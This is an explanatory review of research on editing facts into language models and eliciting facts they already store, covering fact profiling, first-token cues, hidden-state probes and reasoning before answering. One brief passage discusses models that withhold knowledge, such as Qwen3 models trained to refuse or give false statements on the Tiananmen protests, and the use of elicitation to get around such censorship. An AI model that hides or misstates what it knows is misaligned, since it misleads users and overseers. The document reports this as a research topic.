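# Editing and eliciting knowledge in language models: when to change what a model stores and when to draw out what it already stores

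## What it means for a model to store a fact, and the two ways to intervene

A large language model is a neural network that learns many facts by learning to predict text. It will usually complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without consulting an outside source. When it answers a factual question wrongly, a person can try to correct it in two ways. Knowledge editing changes the model so that it gives an answer the person supplies. Knowledge elicitation gets the model to produce an answer it already stores, without the person supplying it.

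Interest in editing arose mainly because facts go out of date and retraining a whole model is expensive. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Sinitsin and colleagues in 2020. Work on elicitation comes partly from research into why models miss questions whose answers they appear to store, and partly from AI safety. For example, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies models that have a piece of information and do not disclose it.

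### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as a loop in which the system chooses a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Sampling chooses the token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. The difference matters for factual questions because a correct answer can appear in one sample out of fifty but never under greedy decoding.

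The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. A large model has billions of them, sometimes trillions. Changing one fact, such as the capital of France, is a research problem because no single weight holds it and the model contains no table where someone could look it up and overwrite it.

Large language models are normally transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, i.e., a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. The vector that the model has computed for a token at a given layer is a hidden state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

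$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The layer computes it by adding the attention output $a_i^{(l)}$ and the feed-forward output $m_i^{(l)}$ to the token's hidden state from the previous layer. Many papers call the feed-forward part the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores how well that token's vector matches the vectors of the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", attention lets the hidden state at "of" draw on "Space Needle" several tokens earlier. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, multiplying its vector by a matrix of weights, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying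 the result by a second matrix. Each layer has its own pair of matrices, which it uses for all tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and "Seattle" should get the highest.

Hidden states are vectors, so a researcher can collect them and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. Iyyer (2024), in the lecture slides *Probing / interpretability*, stresses that the model itself is not trained further. A probe might learn, for example, to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true. Hidden knowledge is knowledge that a probe can detect in the hidden states but that does not show in the model's outputs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it when it answers.

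Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, most of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The weights come to store facts in the process, because a model cannot reliably finish a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* unless something in it connects the title with Virginia Woolf. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, to match people's preferences between answers, and, through reinforcement learning, to reward answers that a program can check. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces the computing resources fine-tuning needs by freezing the pretrained weights and training only small matrices added to each layer.

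Prompting means giving the model text to continue or a question to answer. It changes no weights, but it can alter behaviour a great deal because every later token depends on the prompt. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

### Facts, encoding and recall

Research on editing commonly represents a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Space Needle, city, Seattle). This notation is convenient because it isolates the object, which is the part an edit is meant to change, but it is a simplification. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from Wikipedia passages, where the relation between two entities is often too involved for a single label, so it treats a fact as a proposition that links a subject to an object.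 Because this definition keeps the order of the two, it distinguishes a direct question, which asks for the object, from a reverse question, which asks for the subject.

Storing a fact differs from producing it on request. Calderon and colleagues call the first encoding and the second recall, terms borrowed from the study of human memory. They define both by what a model does, since outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most leading models. To test encoding, they give the model a setting close to the one in which it probably met the fact during pretraining, such as the original Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. If the model supplies the missing words, it encodes the fact. To test whether it also "knows" the fact, as they use the word, they ask ordinary questions in several phrasings and in both directions.

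The two definitions differ in how much success they demand. Let $g(q)$ be the share of correct answers among the gradable answers to a question $q$, let $E_f$ be the set of encoding tasks for a fact $f$, and let $Q_f$ be the set of ordinary questions about it. Then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } \exists\, q \in E_f : g(q) > \tau, \qquad f \text{ is known if } \forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > \tau,$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set at one half. A single success in a favourable context is enough for encoding, because the answer must have come from somewhere. Knowledge requires success on every question, because an answer that depends on the wording is of little use to someone who does not know which wording works. A recall failure is an error on a fact that the model encodes.

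Definitions based on behaviour can misclassify facts. A model may store a fact but still fail the encoding tasks, so the test wrongly counts the fact as missing. The test can also count a fact as stored when the model worked out the answer instead. To limit this second error, Calderon and colleagues measure encoding without thinking, which means the model can't generate intermediate text before it answers, since it could use that text to infer the fact from others.

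The same distinction applies to falsehoods. A model can encode (Australia, capital, Sydney) just as it encodes a truth, and can recall it fluently.

### Who supplies the answer

What separates editing from elicitation is who supplies the answer. In editing, the person does. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes the operation as replacing $(s, r, o)$ with $(s, r, o^*)$, where $o^*$ is the new object. Salehoof and colleagues use a more general notation. An edit request is a pair $(x_e, y_e)$, an input together with the output that the person wants for it, and an ideal editor turns the original model $f_\theta$ into an edited model $f_{\theta_e}$ such that

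$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ asks for the edited fact, in whatever wording,} \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula also sets a demanding standard, because everything outside the scope of the edit must stay exactly as it was. The important symbol here is $y_e$, because there is no edit to make without it. ROME, a method that rewrites a fact directly in the weights, therefore needs its user to supply a new object. In Meng and colleagues' example, the user asks for the Space Needle to be in Paris. That is false, but the method works the same way whether or not the new object is true.

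Asking a model to think before answering is elicitation because the request doesn't supply the object of the fact. The request may help the model recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle, even though the user hasn't mentioned Seattle.

Whether an intervention changes the weights does not reliably distinguish editing from elicitation. In many cases editing changes them and elicitation does not, but there are exceptions on both sides.

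*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) describes in-context knowledge editing, in which the user places a new fact in the prompt before the question. Asked "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", a model that encodes the fact should answer "Paris". If the prompt first states that the tower is in another city and demonstrates how to treat such statements, the model should name that city instead. The literature classes this as editing even though the model's weights don't change, and *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes frozen weights in its definition of the technique. By the same reasoning, a prompt that includes a retrieved document containing the answer also counts as editing.

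Conversely, fine-tuning can elicit knowledge that a model already stores. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) fine-tunes a model on labels that the model generated itself. The algorithm starts from unlabelled examples, such as claims that are either true or false, and searches for a set of labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can each predict from all the others. The researchers provide the claims and a few consistency rules, such as that two different answers to one question cannot both be true, but they don't tell the model which claims are true.

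Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer factual questions directly, and a grader with access to the correct answers marks each attempt as right or wrong. They remove from the test set every question about a fact that also occurs in training, so no one has supplied the answers to the test questions during training. For the facts in those questions, the training is elicitation, even though it changes the weights. The classification is less clear for the training facts. The reward doesn't contain the answer, and the model has to produce it before the reward can reinforce it, but the grader's answers determine which attempts the training strengthens. We therefore have to classify each fact separately, and one training run can be elicitation for some facts and editing for others.

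Multiple-choice questions are another borderline case because they show the right answer among wrong ones without marking it. Choosing correctly is better described as recognition than as recall.

An editor must already know the right answer, and one who is mistaken will write the mistake into the model. Someone can elicit knowledge without knowing the answer, which is an advantage when nobody knows it, but they then need another way to judge whether the model's output is true.

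### Four situations behind a wrong answer

A model can give a wrong answer for at least four reasons, and it is hard to tell which one applies from the answer alone. Each reason seems to call for one of the two interventions, but these pairings are first guesses that need testing.

The fact may be absent from the model. A model whose training text ends in December 2025 cannot have stored the winner of the football World Cup held in the summer of 2026. Older facts can also be absent if the training data hardly mentioned them or the model was too small to retain them. Elicitation cannot recover an absent fact, and pressing the model for an answer invites a guess. For such failures, Calderon and colleagues recommend changing pretraining by using more data or a larger model, which requires a developer with time and money. For anyone who has to work with the model as it is, editing through the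 weights or the prompt looks like the natural choice.

A model may also store something false or outdated. Salehoof and colleagues give the example of a model that names Joe Biden as president of the United States, which was correct until January 2025. Recall is working here, so better elicitation would presumably only bring out the outdated answer more reliably. Editing again seems the right tool, but it has to be done carefully, because the edited model should still name Biden when someone asks who was president in 2023.

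In other cases, the model stores the right answer but fails to recall it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model may correctly say where Oasis first played but fail to answer this reverse question, a pattern known as the reversal curse. Elicitation seems the better choice here, starting with something as simple as asking the model to think first. Someone who knows the answer could edit it in, but they would be supplying a fact the model already has, and they would have to do the same for every other fact it fails to recall.

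Finally, a model may store an answer that it does not state by default, which Cywiński and colleagues call secret knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a case that no experimenter arranged. The developers of the Chinese Qwen3 models trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects, and questions about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 often lead to refusals or false statements. The same models occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they store the information. Unlike in the Boardwalk example, a more careful question may not help, because training has pushed the models away from the right answer. Elicitation still appears to be the appropriate response, probably in a form designed to get around the censorship. Editing would require knowing the suppressed facts beforehand, and people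 usually examine an unfamiliar model for withheld information because they don't know those facts.

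## Finding out whether a fact is missing, wrong or out of reach

A wrong answer does not show which of the four faults caused it, so repairing it requires further tests. Some tests require only the ability to send the model questions, while others require control over how its response begins or access to its hidden states. All of them require the tester to know the correct answer already. For a question that nobody can answer, the tester can only run them on similar questions with known answers and assume that the model behaves the same way on the unanswered one.

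Before running any of them, it is worth checking that the answer is actually wrong. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. A grader that accepted only exact matches had marked a model's answers to these questions correct before fine-tuning and incorrect afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the grader rejected the answer because of its format or wordiness. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered correct answers to 90% of the 300 questions. Someone who trusted the grader would have concluded that fine-tuning had erased the facts.

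### Profiling a fact by asking about it

The least demanding procedure uses only a model's outputs. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds in one favourable context, and as known if it succeeds on every ordinary question. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, tests for both with ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

Two tasks measure encoding. In one, the model continues the source passage from just before the answer. In the other, it reads the same passage with a direct question in place of the last sentence, because a chat model may continue a text plausibly without naming the answer. Four tasks measure knowledge, using two direct questions and two reverse questions. In each pair, one question is close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is conversational. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of those questions.

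For every task, the researchers sampled eight responses at temperature 1, since a single response could be right or wrong by luck. Another language model graded the responses against the reference answer. The grade $g(q)$ is the fraction of correct responses among those marked correct or incorrect, which excludes responses that are only partly right or that the grader cannot judge. For example, three correct responses, one incorrect response and four excluded responses give a grade of $3/(3+1) = 0.75$, which is above the threshold of 0.5.

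One of the benchmark's facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Suppose a model names Paterson in seven of eight completions of the Wikipedia passage. Its grade is 0.875, so it encodes the fact. When asked directly for the bassist, it answers correctly six times out of eight with one wording and five times with the other. Both grades are above one half, so it passes both questions. When asked the reverse, which band Paterson formed, it answers correctly only once with one wording and twice with the other, so it fails both. The model therefore doesn't know the fact without thinking, though a benchmark that asked only a direct question would probably mark it correct. If it passes all four questions when it thinks first, the fact falls under "recall with thinking". If it still fails the reverse questions, the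 fact is a recall failure.

The table sorts facts into five profiles by whether a model encodes them and whether it knows them with and without thinking. The last four columns show the percentage of facts Calderon and colleagues found in each profile for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 (two of the strongest models they tested), GPT-5.2, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google.

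| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
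| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The study covered 13 models and more than four million graded responses. Its main finding is that frontier models encode 95 to 98% of the facts. This is true of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 encodes 92.1%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 fail to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite encoding them. (The paper's introduction gives 25 to 33%, which does not match its detailed results.) With thinking, they still fail to recall 11% and 12%.

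The likely cause of an error therefore depends on the model. Among the facts that GPT-5.2 does not know even with thinking, more than 70% are recall failures. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, fails to encode 85% of the facts, so its errors usually mean that the fact is missing. Larger Gemma models store far more facts. Because a model can only fail to recall what it has stored, recall failures also rise, from 13% of facts at one billion parameters (weights) to about 32% at 27 billion.

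The high encoding rates were measured on Wikipedia facts, which are relatively prominent and which developers probably prioritise in their training data. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often models encode facts such as a company's internal procedures or a village's local history. The encoding test is also harder to run on such facts, because the tester may have no source passage to cut off. A passage can also help a model guess. To limit this, the researchers excluded thinking and chose answers that the text does not reveal, but a tester may still be unable to tell a guess from a memory.

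Profiling a single fact takes about 80 responses, covering two encoding tasks without thinking and four questions asked both with and without thinking. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes a looser test, in which a model has accessible knowledge if any rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting makes it answer correctly. This is convenient for investigating a single puzzling error, but the more variations the tester tries, the more likely one is to succeed by chance. Rephrasing may also be the least useful variation. In 104 statistical comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and conversational ones. Wording could still matter for individual facts, but thinking, the source passage and the direction of the question made much more difference overall.

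### Rare facts and reverse questions

Rare facts are one of two kinds of fact that account for many recall failures. Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by how often people view a fact's Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. For the strongest models, an error on an obscure Wikipedia fact is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing. Earlier researchers usually took such errors as a sign that models lack the capacity to store obscure facts, an explanation that still fits small models.

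Reverse questions are the other difficult kind. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues documented the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails when asked what B is. A common explanation is that the model learns the association in only one direction. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer encoded facts through reverse questions than through direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 74% through reverse questions and 82.9% through direct ones.

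On multiple-choice questions, nine of the thirteen models did better on the reverse versions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. If the reverse association were absent, the models should have done worse on reverse questions in this format too. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that the models have some usable association in the reverse direction, though perhaps a weaker one. A model can pick the right name out of four by eliminating the others, which takes less information than producing the name unaided.

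Selecting encoded facts could also bias the comparison towards facts that a model handles well when asked directly, because both encoding tasks have the same answer as the direct questions. The researchers repeated the analysis on all facts, encoded or not, and the gap remained.

Because of the reversal curse, a model can answer both direct questions but fail a reverse one, in which case it does not "know" the fact under this definition. Someone who needs only the direct answer should look at the grades for the direct questions, since a failure in the profile may never affect them.

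Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap from nine points to two. Across the models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not directly know, against fewer than 20% of the facts it did not encode. So if such a model consistently answers correctly after thinking, that is a sign that it had stored the fact. The sign is less reliable in models without that training. Prompting the larger Gemma models to reason step by step made them more likely to produce the right answer at least once, but they gave it less consistently.

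### Supplying the first token

A tester who can control how a response begins can use a more targeted test, which Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) call first-token cueing in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They start the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let greedy decoding produce the rest. The name comes from an analogy with people who cannot produce a word until they hear its first sound. If the model completes the answer, it may have originally erred because it started with the wrong token rather than because it lacked the fact.

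The tests covered 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. The main English results pool three question sets and exclude single-token answers, since the cue would then be the whole answer. The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of errors, depending on the model, and at least 40% in all but the three weakest models. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, made 4,628 errors on 12,253 questions. The cue corrected 46.3% of those errors but also turned 5.5% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

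Several controls show that the effect depends on the correct token rather than on interruption alone. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 percentage points on average. In further checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening phrase made no difference.

The cue gives away part of the answer, so a model that has never stored the host city of the 1900 Olympics could guess "Paris" from the letter P. Sok and colleagues therefore call the errors that the cue corrects "cue-recoverable" and look for separate evidence that the model stored the answers.

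When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned without a cue, at least one of 16 sampled chains of reasoning reached the right answer for 77% of the cue-recoverable errors, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%. The overlap suggests that many of the answers were within the model's reach. But one success in 16 is a lenient standard, and a model can derive an answer by reasoning as well as recall it.

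The other piece of evidence more directly addresses the objection that the cue works only by narrowing the options. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and they compared pairs in which the model had originally assigned the two tokens about equal probability. If the objection were right, the model should continue from both tokens with equal confidence. Instead, four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

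This is good evidence that the models respond to more than the hint, but much weaker evidence about any one fact, because in a third or more of cases the model was more confident after the wrong start. When a cue succeeds, a tester should suspect a recall failure, then check whether the model also gives the answer in a favourable context or after thinking.

A failed cue is not conclusive either, because how much a cue helps depends on how the model splits words into tokens. In Russian the first token is often a single letter, and the gains were among the smallest even though the models' ordinary accuracy in Russian was fairly high. The cue also worked less well when the model had given the correct first token a very low probability. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors in which that token ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it ranked below the top thousand.

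First-token cueing cannot be used to answer questions, because the tester has to take the cue from the correct answer. Trying many possible starts does not solve the problem. One experiment with Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and used the model's scores to choose among the completed answers. Two-thirds of the questions had a correct candidate, but the search gained only about as much as beam search, a standard method that tracks several partial answers at once. The model usually scored its original wrong start higher than the correct one.

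### Scoring answers from hidden states

The third test needs access to the model's internal computations, which in practice means open weights. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by whether a model can rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $A$ be a set of correct answers to a question $q$, for example different ways of writing the same name, and let $W$ be a set of plausible wrong answers. Let $S(q,a)$ be any score computed from the model for answer $a$. Then

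$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the correct answer scores higher and zero otherwise, so $K$ is the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs that the score ranks correctly. When the question about a fact can be phrased in several ways, the full definition averages $K$ over the phrasings, but the experiments used one phrasing per fact to save computation.

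Comparing external and internal scores separates expressed knowledge from hidden knowledge. External scores use only the model's token probabilities. They include the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when prompted to check it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden states. If the internal score gives a statistically significantly higher $K$ across a set of facts than the best external score, the researchers count the difference as hidden knowledge.

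One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them got only three pairs right, because "BMW" ranked above both correct answers and "Volvo Buses" ranked below all four incorrect ones. Asking the model to check each answer got five pairs right. The probe got all eight right, so $K = 1$.

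The main experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it had not appeared. The internal $K$ exceeded the best external one for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B, so hidden knowledge measured in one model is a poor guide to another.

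For 9% of questions, the model never generated the reference answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that the model gave the answer a probability below 1%. A thousand wrong answers therefore don't show that a fact is absent, since the hidden states may still identify the answer.

#### Whether a probe measures the model's knowledge

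A trained probe might add knowledge of its own, so Gekhman and colleagues used a simple linear classifier and removed from its training data any question that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a training question was the answer to a test question. They trained the probe on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had generated. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect whether the model knows an answer, rather than which answer is right.

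These precautions make it unlikely that the probe memorised the test answers, but it could still have learned superficial signs of a correct answer. The correct answers in its training data came from greedy decoding and matched the reference exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. The probe could have used differences in form between the two groups, and those differences might also favour a reference answer that the researchers had added by hand.

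Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show that this concern is realistic. When they asked models to write out the conclusions of logical arguments, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the hidden states. They criticize earlier studies of hidden knowledge for not making this comparison.

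Their other main result is that knowledge that seems hidden can already be present in the output probabilities. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, where AUC is the chance that a random valid case scores higher than a random invalid one. But the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.89 without a probe. The model favoured "yes" so strongly that every case fell on the "yes" side of the default cut-off, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

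It is debatable how far this undermines the 40% gap. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with output probabilities, including the model's judgement of each answer. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain their gap, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores for one question, which a uniform bias towards "yes" would not change. Villuri and colleagues also studied logic and maze problems rather than recall of facts. The more serious objection is still that the probe may rely on superficial cues. Comparing it with a classifier that sees only the text of the answers would help to settle this.

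A probe that works for one kind of question may also fail for another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on hidden states transfer poorly across domains and tasks, especially when the new domain differs markedly from the training data. A tester diagnosing errors about medicines should therefore not rely on a probe trained on questions about record labels. Even a probe that ranks the right answer first does not show whether ordinary prompting could bring that answer out. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may simply be knowledge the model recalls only in the right context.

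### Telling a stored falsehood from a failed recall

None of the three procedures was built to identify a stored falsehood. WikiProfile leaves out facts that change over time. It records whether an answer is wrong, but its profiles do not distinguish between different wrong answers. It can therefore record an encoding failure both for a model that has never stored Australia's capital and for one that has stored Sydney as the capital.

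The tester can also apply the same tests to the wrong answer, counting how often the model says "Sydney" across samples, wordings and contexts, and asking the reverse question, which country has Sydney as its capital. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and never gives the right one, even in a favourable passage or after a cue, the best explanation is that it has stored a falsehood. If the wrong answers vary from sample to sample, the model is more likely to be guessing. If it reliably answers "Canberra" in a favourable passage, it has stored the right answer and the error is at least partly one of recall.

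A model that confidently repeats a wrong answer may still store the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted errors by whether the model had the correct knowledge and by how certain it was, and found confident errors both with and without that knowledge. Confident errors on facts that the model could answer correctly elsewhere were also more consistent across prompts than other errors. So when a model keeps answering Sydney for Australia's capital, the tester has to look for Canberra before concluding that the model doesn't store it.

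A tester with access to a model's hidden states can also try steering, which changes those states while the model generates text. Simhi and colleagues reasoned that steering towards truthful answers can only succeed if the model has the right knowledge. In their tests, steering reduced errors by up to 22% when the model had shown that knowledge under other prompts, and by less than 8% when it had not. The difference supports their way of sorting errors into these two groups, but most errors remained in both, so a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model lacks a particular fact.

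Outdated facts are harder to diagnose because a model can store both the old and the new answer. If it names Joe Biden as president of the United States, the tester can ask who held the office in 2023 and in 2025. Correct answers to both would mean that the model has the newer fact and needs a clearer date in the question. Answering "Biden" for both years would suggest that the update is missing or that the model cannot recall it. A passage about 2025 that makes the fact easier to recall, without revealing it, could help to distinguish these last two cases.

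The behavioural tests can fail completely when a model has been trained to withhold an answer. If the model refuses to answer, WikiProfile's grader has nothing to mark, and if the model repeats a falsehood it was trained to give, the result looks like a stored error. Probes may still detect the concealed answer, but finding it usually requires methods designed to overcome the training.

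## Helping a model recall what it already stores

When a model stores a fact but fails to produce it, the easiest remedy is to have it generate reasoning before it answers. Other remedies train the model to recall better, choose among many of its answers, or change its hidden states as it generates text. These take more work to set up because they require questions with known answers and usually access to the weights.

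### Thinking before answering

Thinking has an obvious use in mathematics, where one step depends on another, but it is less obvious why it should help with a question such as who wrote a given book, which has no steps to work through. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied such questions with three models whose thinking can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Both modes use the same weights, so neither can do better by having more facts stored. The study used 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates to ask for spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers.

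They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If two of the 100 answers to a question are correct, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%.

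As $k$ grew, all three models kept scoring higher with thinking than without it on both question sets, and the gap often widened. Thinking nearly doubled the pass@k of Qwen3 32B, the weakest of the three, on SimpleQA-Verified. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap would have closed, because enough samples would find those answers anyway. Thinking therefore produces some right answers that the model would almost never give without it.

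The gain from thinking doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About a tenth of SimpleQA-Verified questions are labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, and thinking helped no more on these than on the rest. The comparison is imprecise because so few questions have these labels, but it gave the researchers reason to look for other explanations.

#### Filler text and related facts

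The extra text may help regardless of its content. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so generating more tokens before the answer gives it more computation. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. They also tried the sentence just once, to check whether the model was only benefiting from being in thinking mode. The repeated version did consistently better, which suggests that the added computation helps.

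On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. For a single answer, filler came close to real thinking, which scored about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions. But no amount of filler matched real thinking on a summary measure that gives more weight to large $k$.

The content of the thinking accounts for much of the remaining difference. On these questions, the model often lists candidates and recalls related facts, but rarely reasons its way to an answer. The researchers extracted those facts, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This raised pass@k well above what it was with filler of the same length. When they instead replaced the original thinking with the facts, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with full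 thinking, using far less text.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. With thinking off again, it still answered Birendra when given that list without the entry that states the answer, but named the seventh king when given filler of equal length. A list with a gap in the right place is a strong hint. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the correct answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

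#### When the recalled facts are invented

The model supplies these related facts itself, so some are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact in all 100 samples per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of samples whose facts were all correct, but in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

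Hard questions could produce both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, without one causing the other. The researchers therefore compared samples within each question, plotting the success rate of samples with false facts against the rate of those without. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. This supports the view that false facts cause wrong answers, but the evidence is weaker than the large overall gaps suggest. Some success rates come from as few as ten samples, and the resulting noise also pulls a fitted slope below 1.

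If false facts do mislead the model, discarding the thinking that contains them should help. In a simulation, keeping only samples that recalled some facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring all those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same steps raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and then 59.8%. This method has limited use for answering questions, because the checker that verifies the facts searches the web and could look up the answer instead. The researchers suggest rewarding correct intermediate facts during training, so that the checker would be needed only then.

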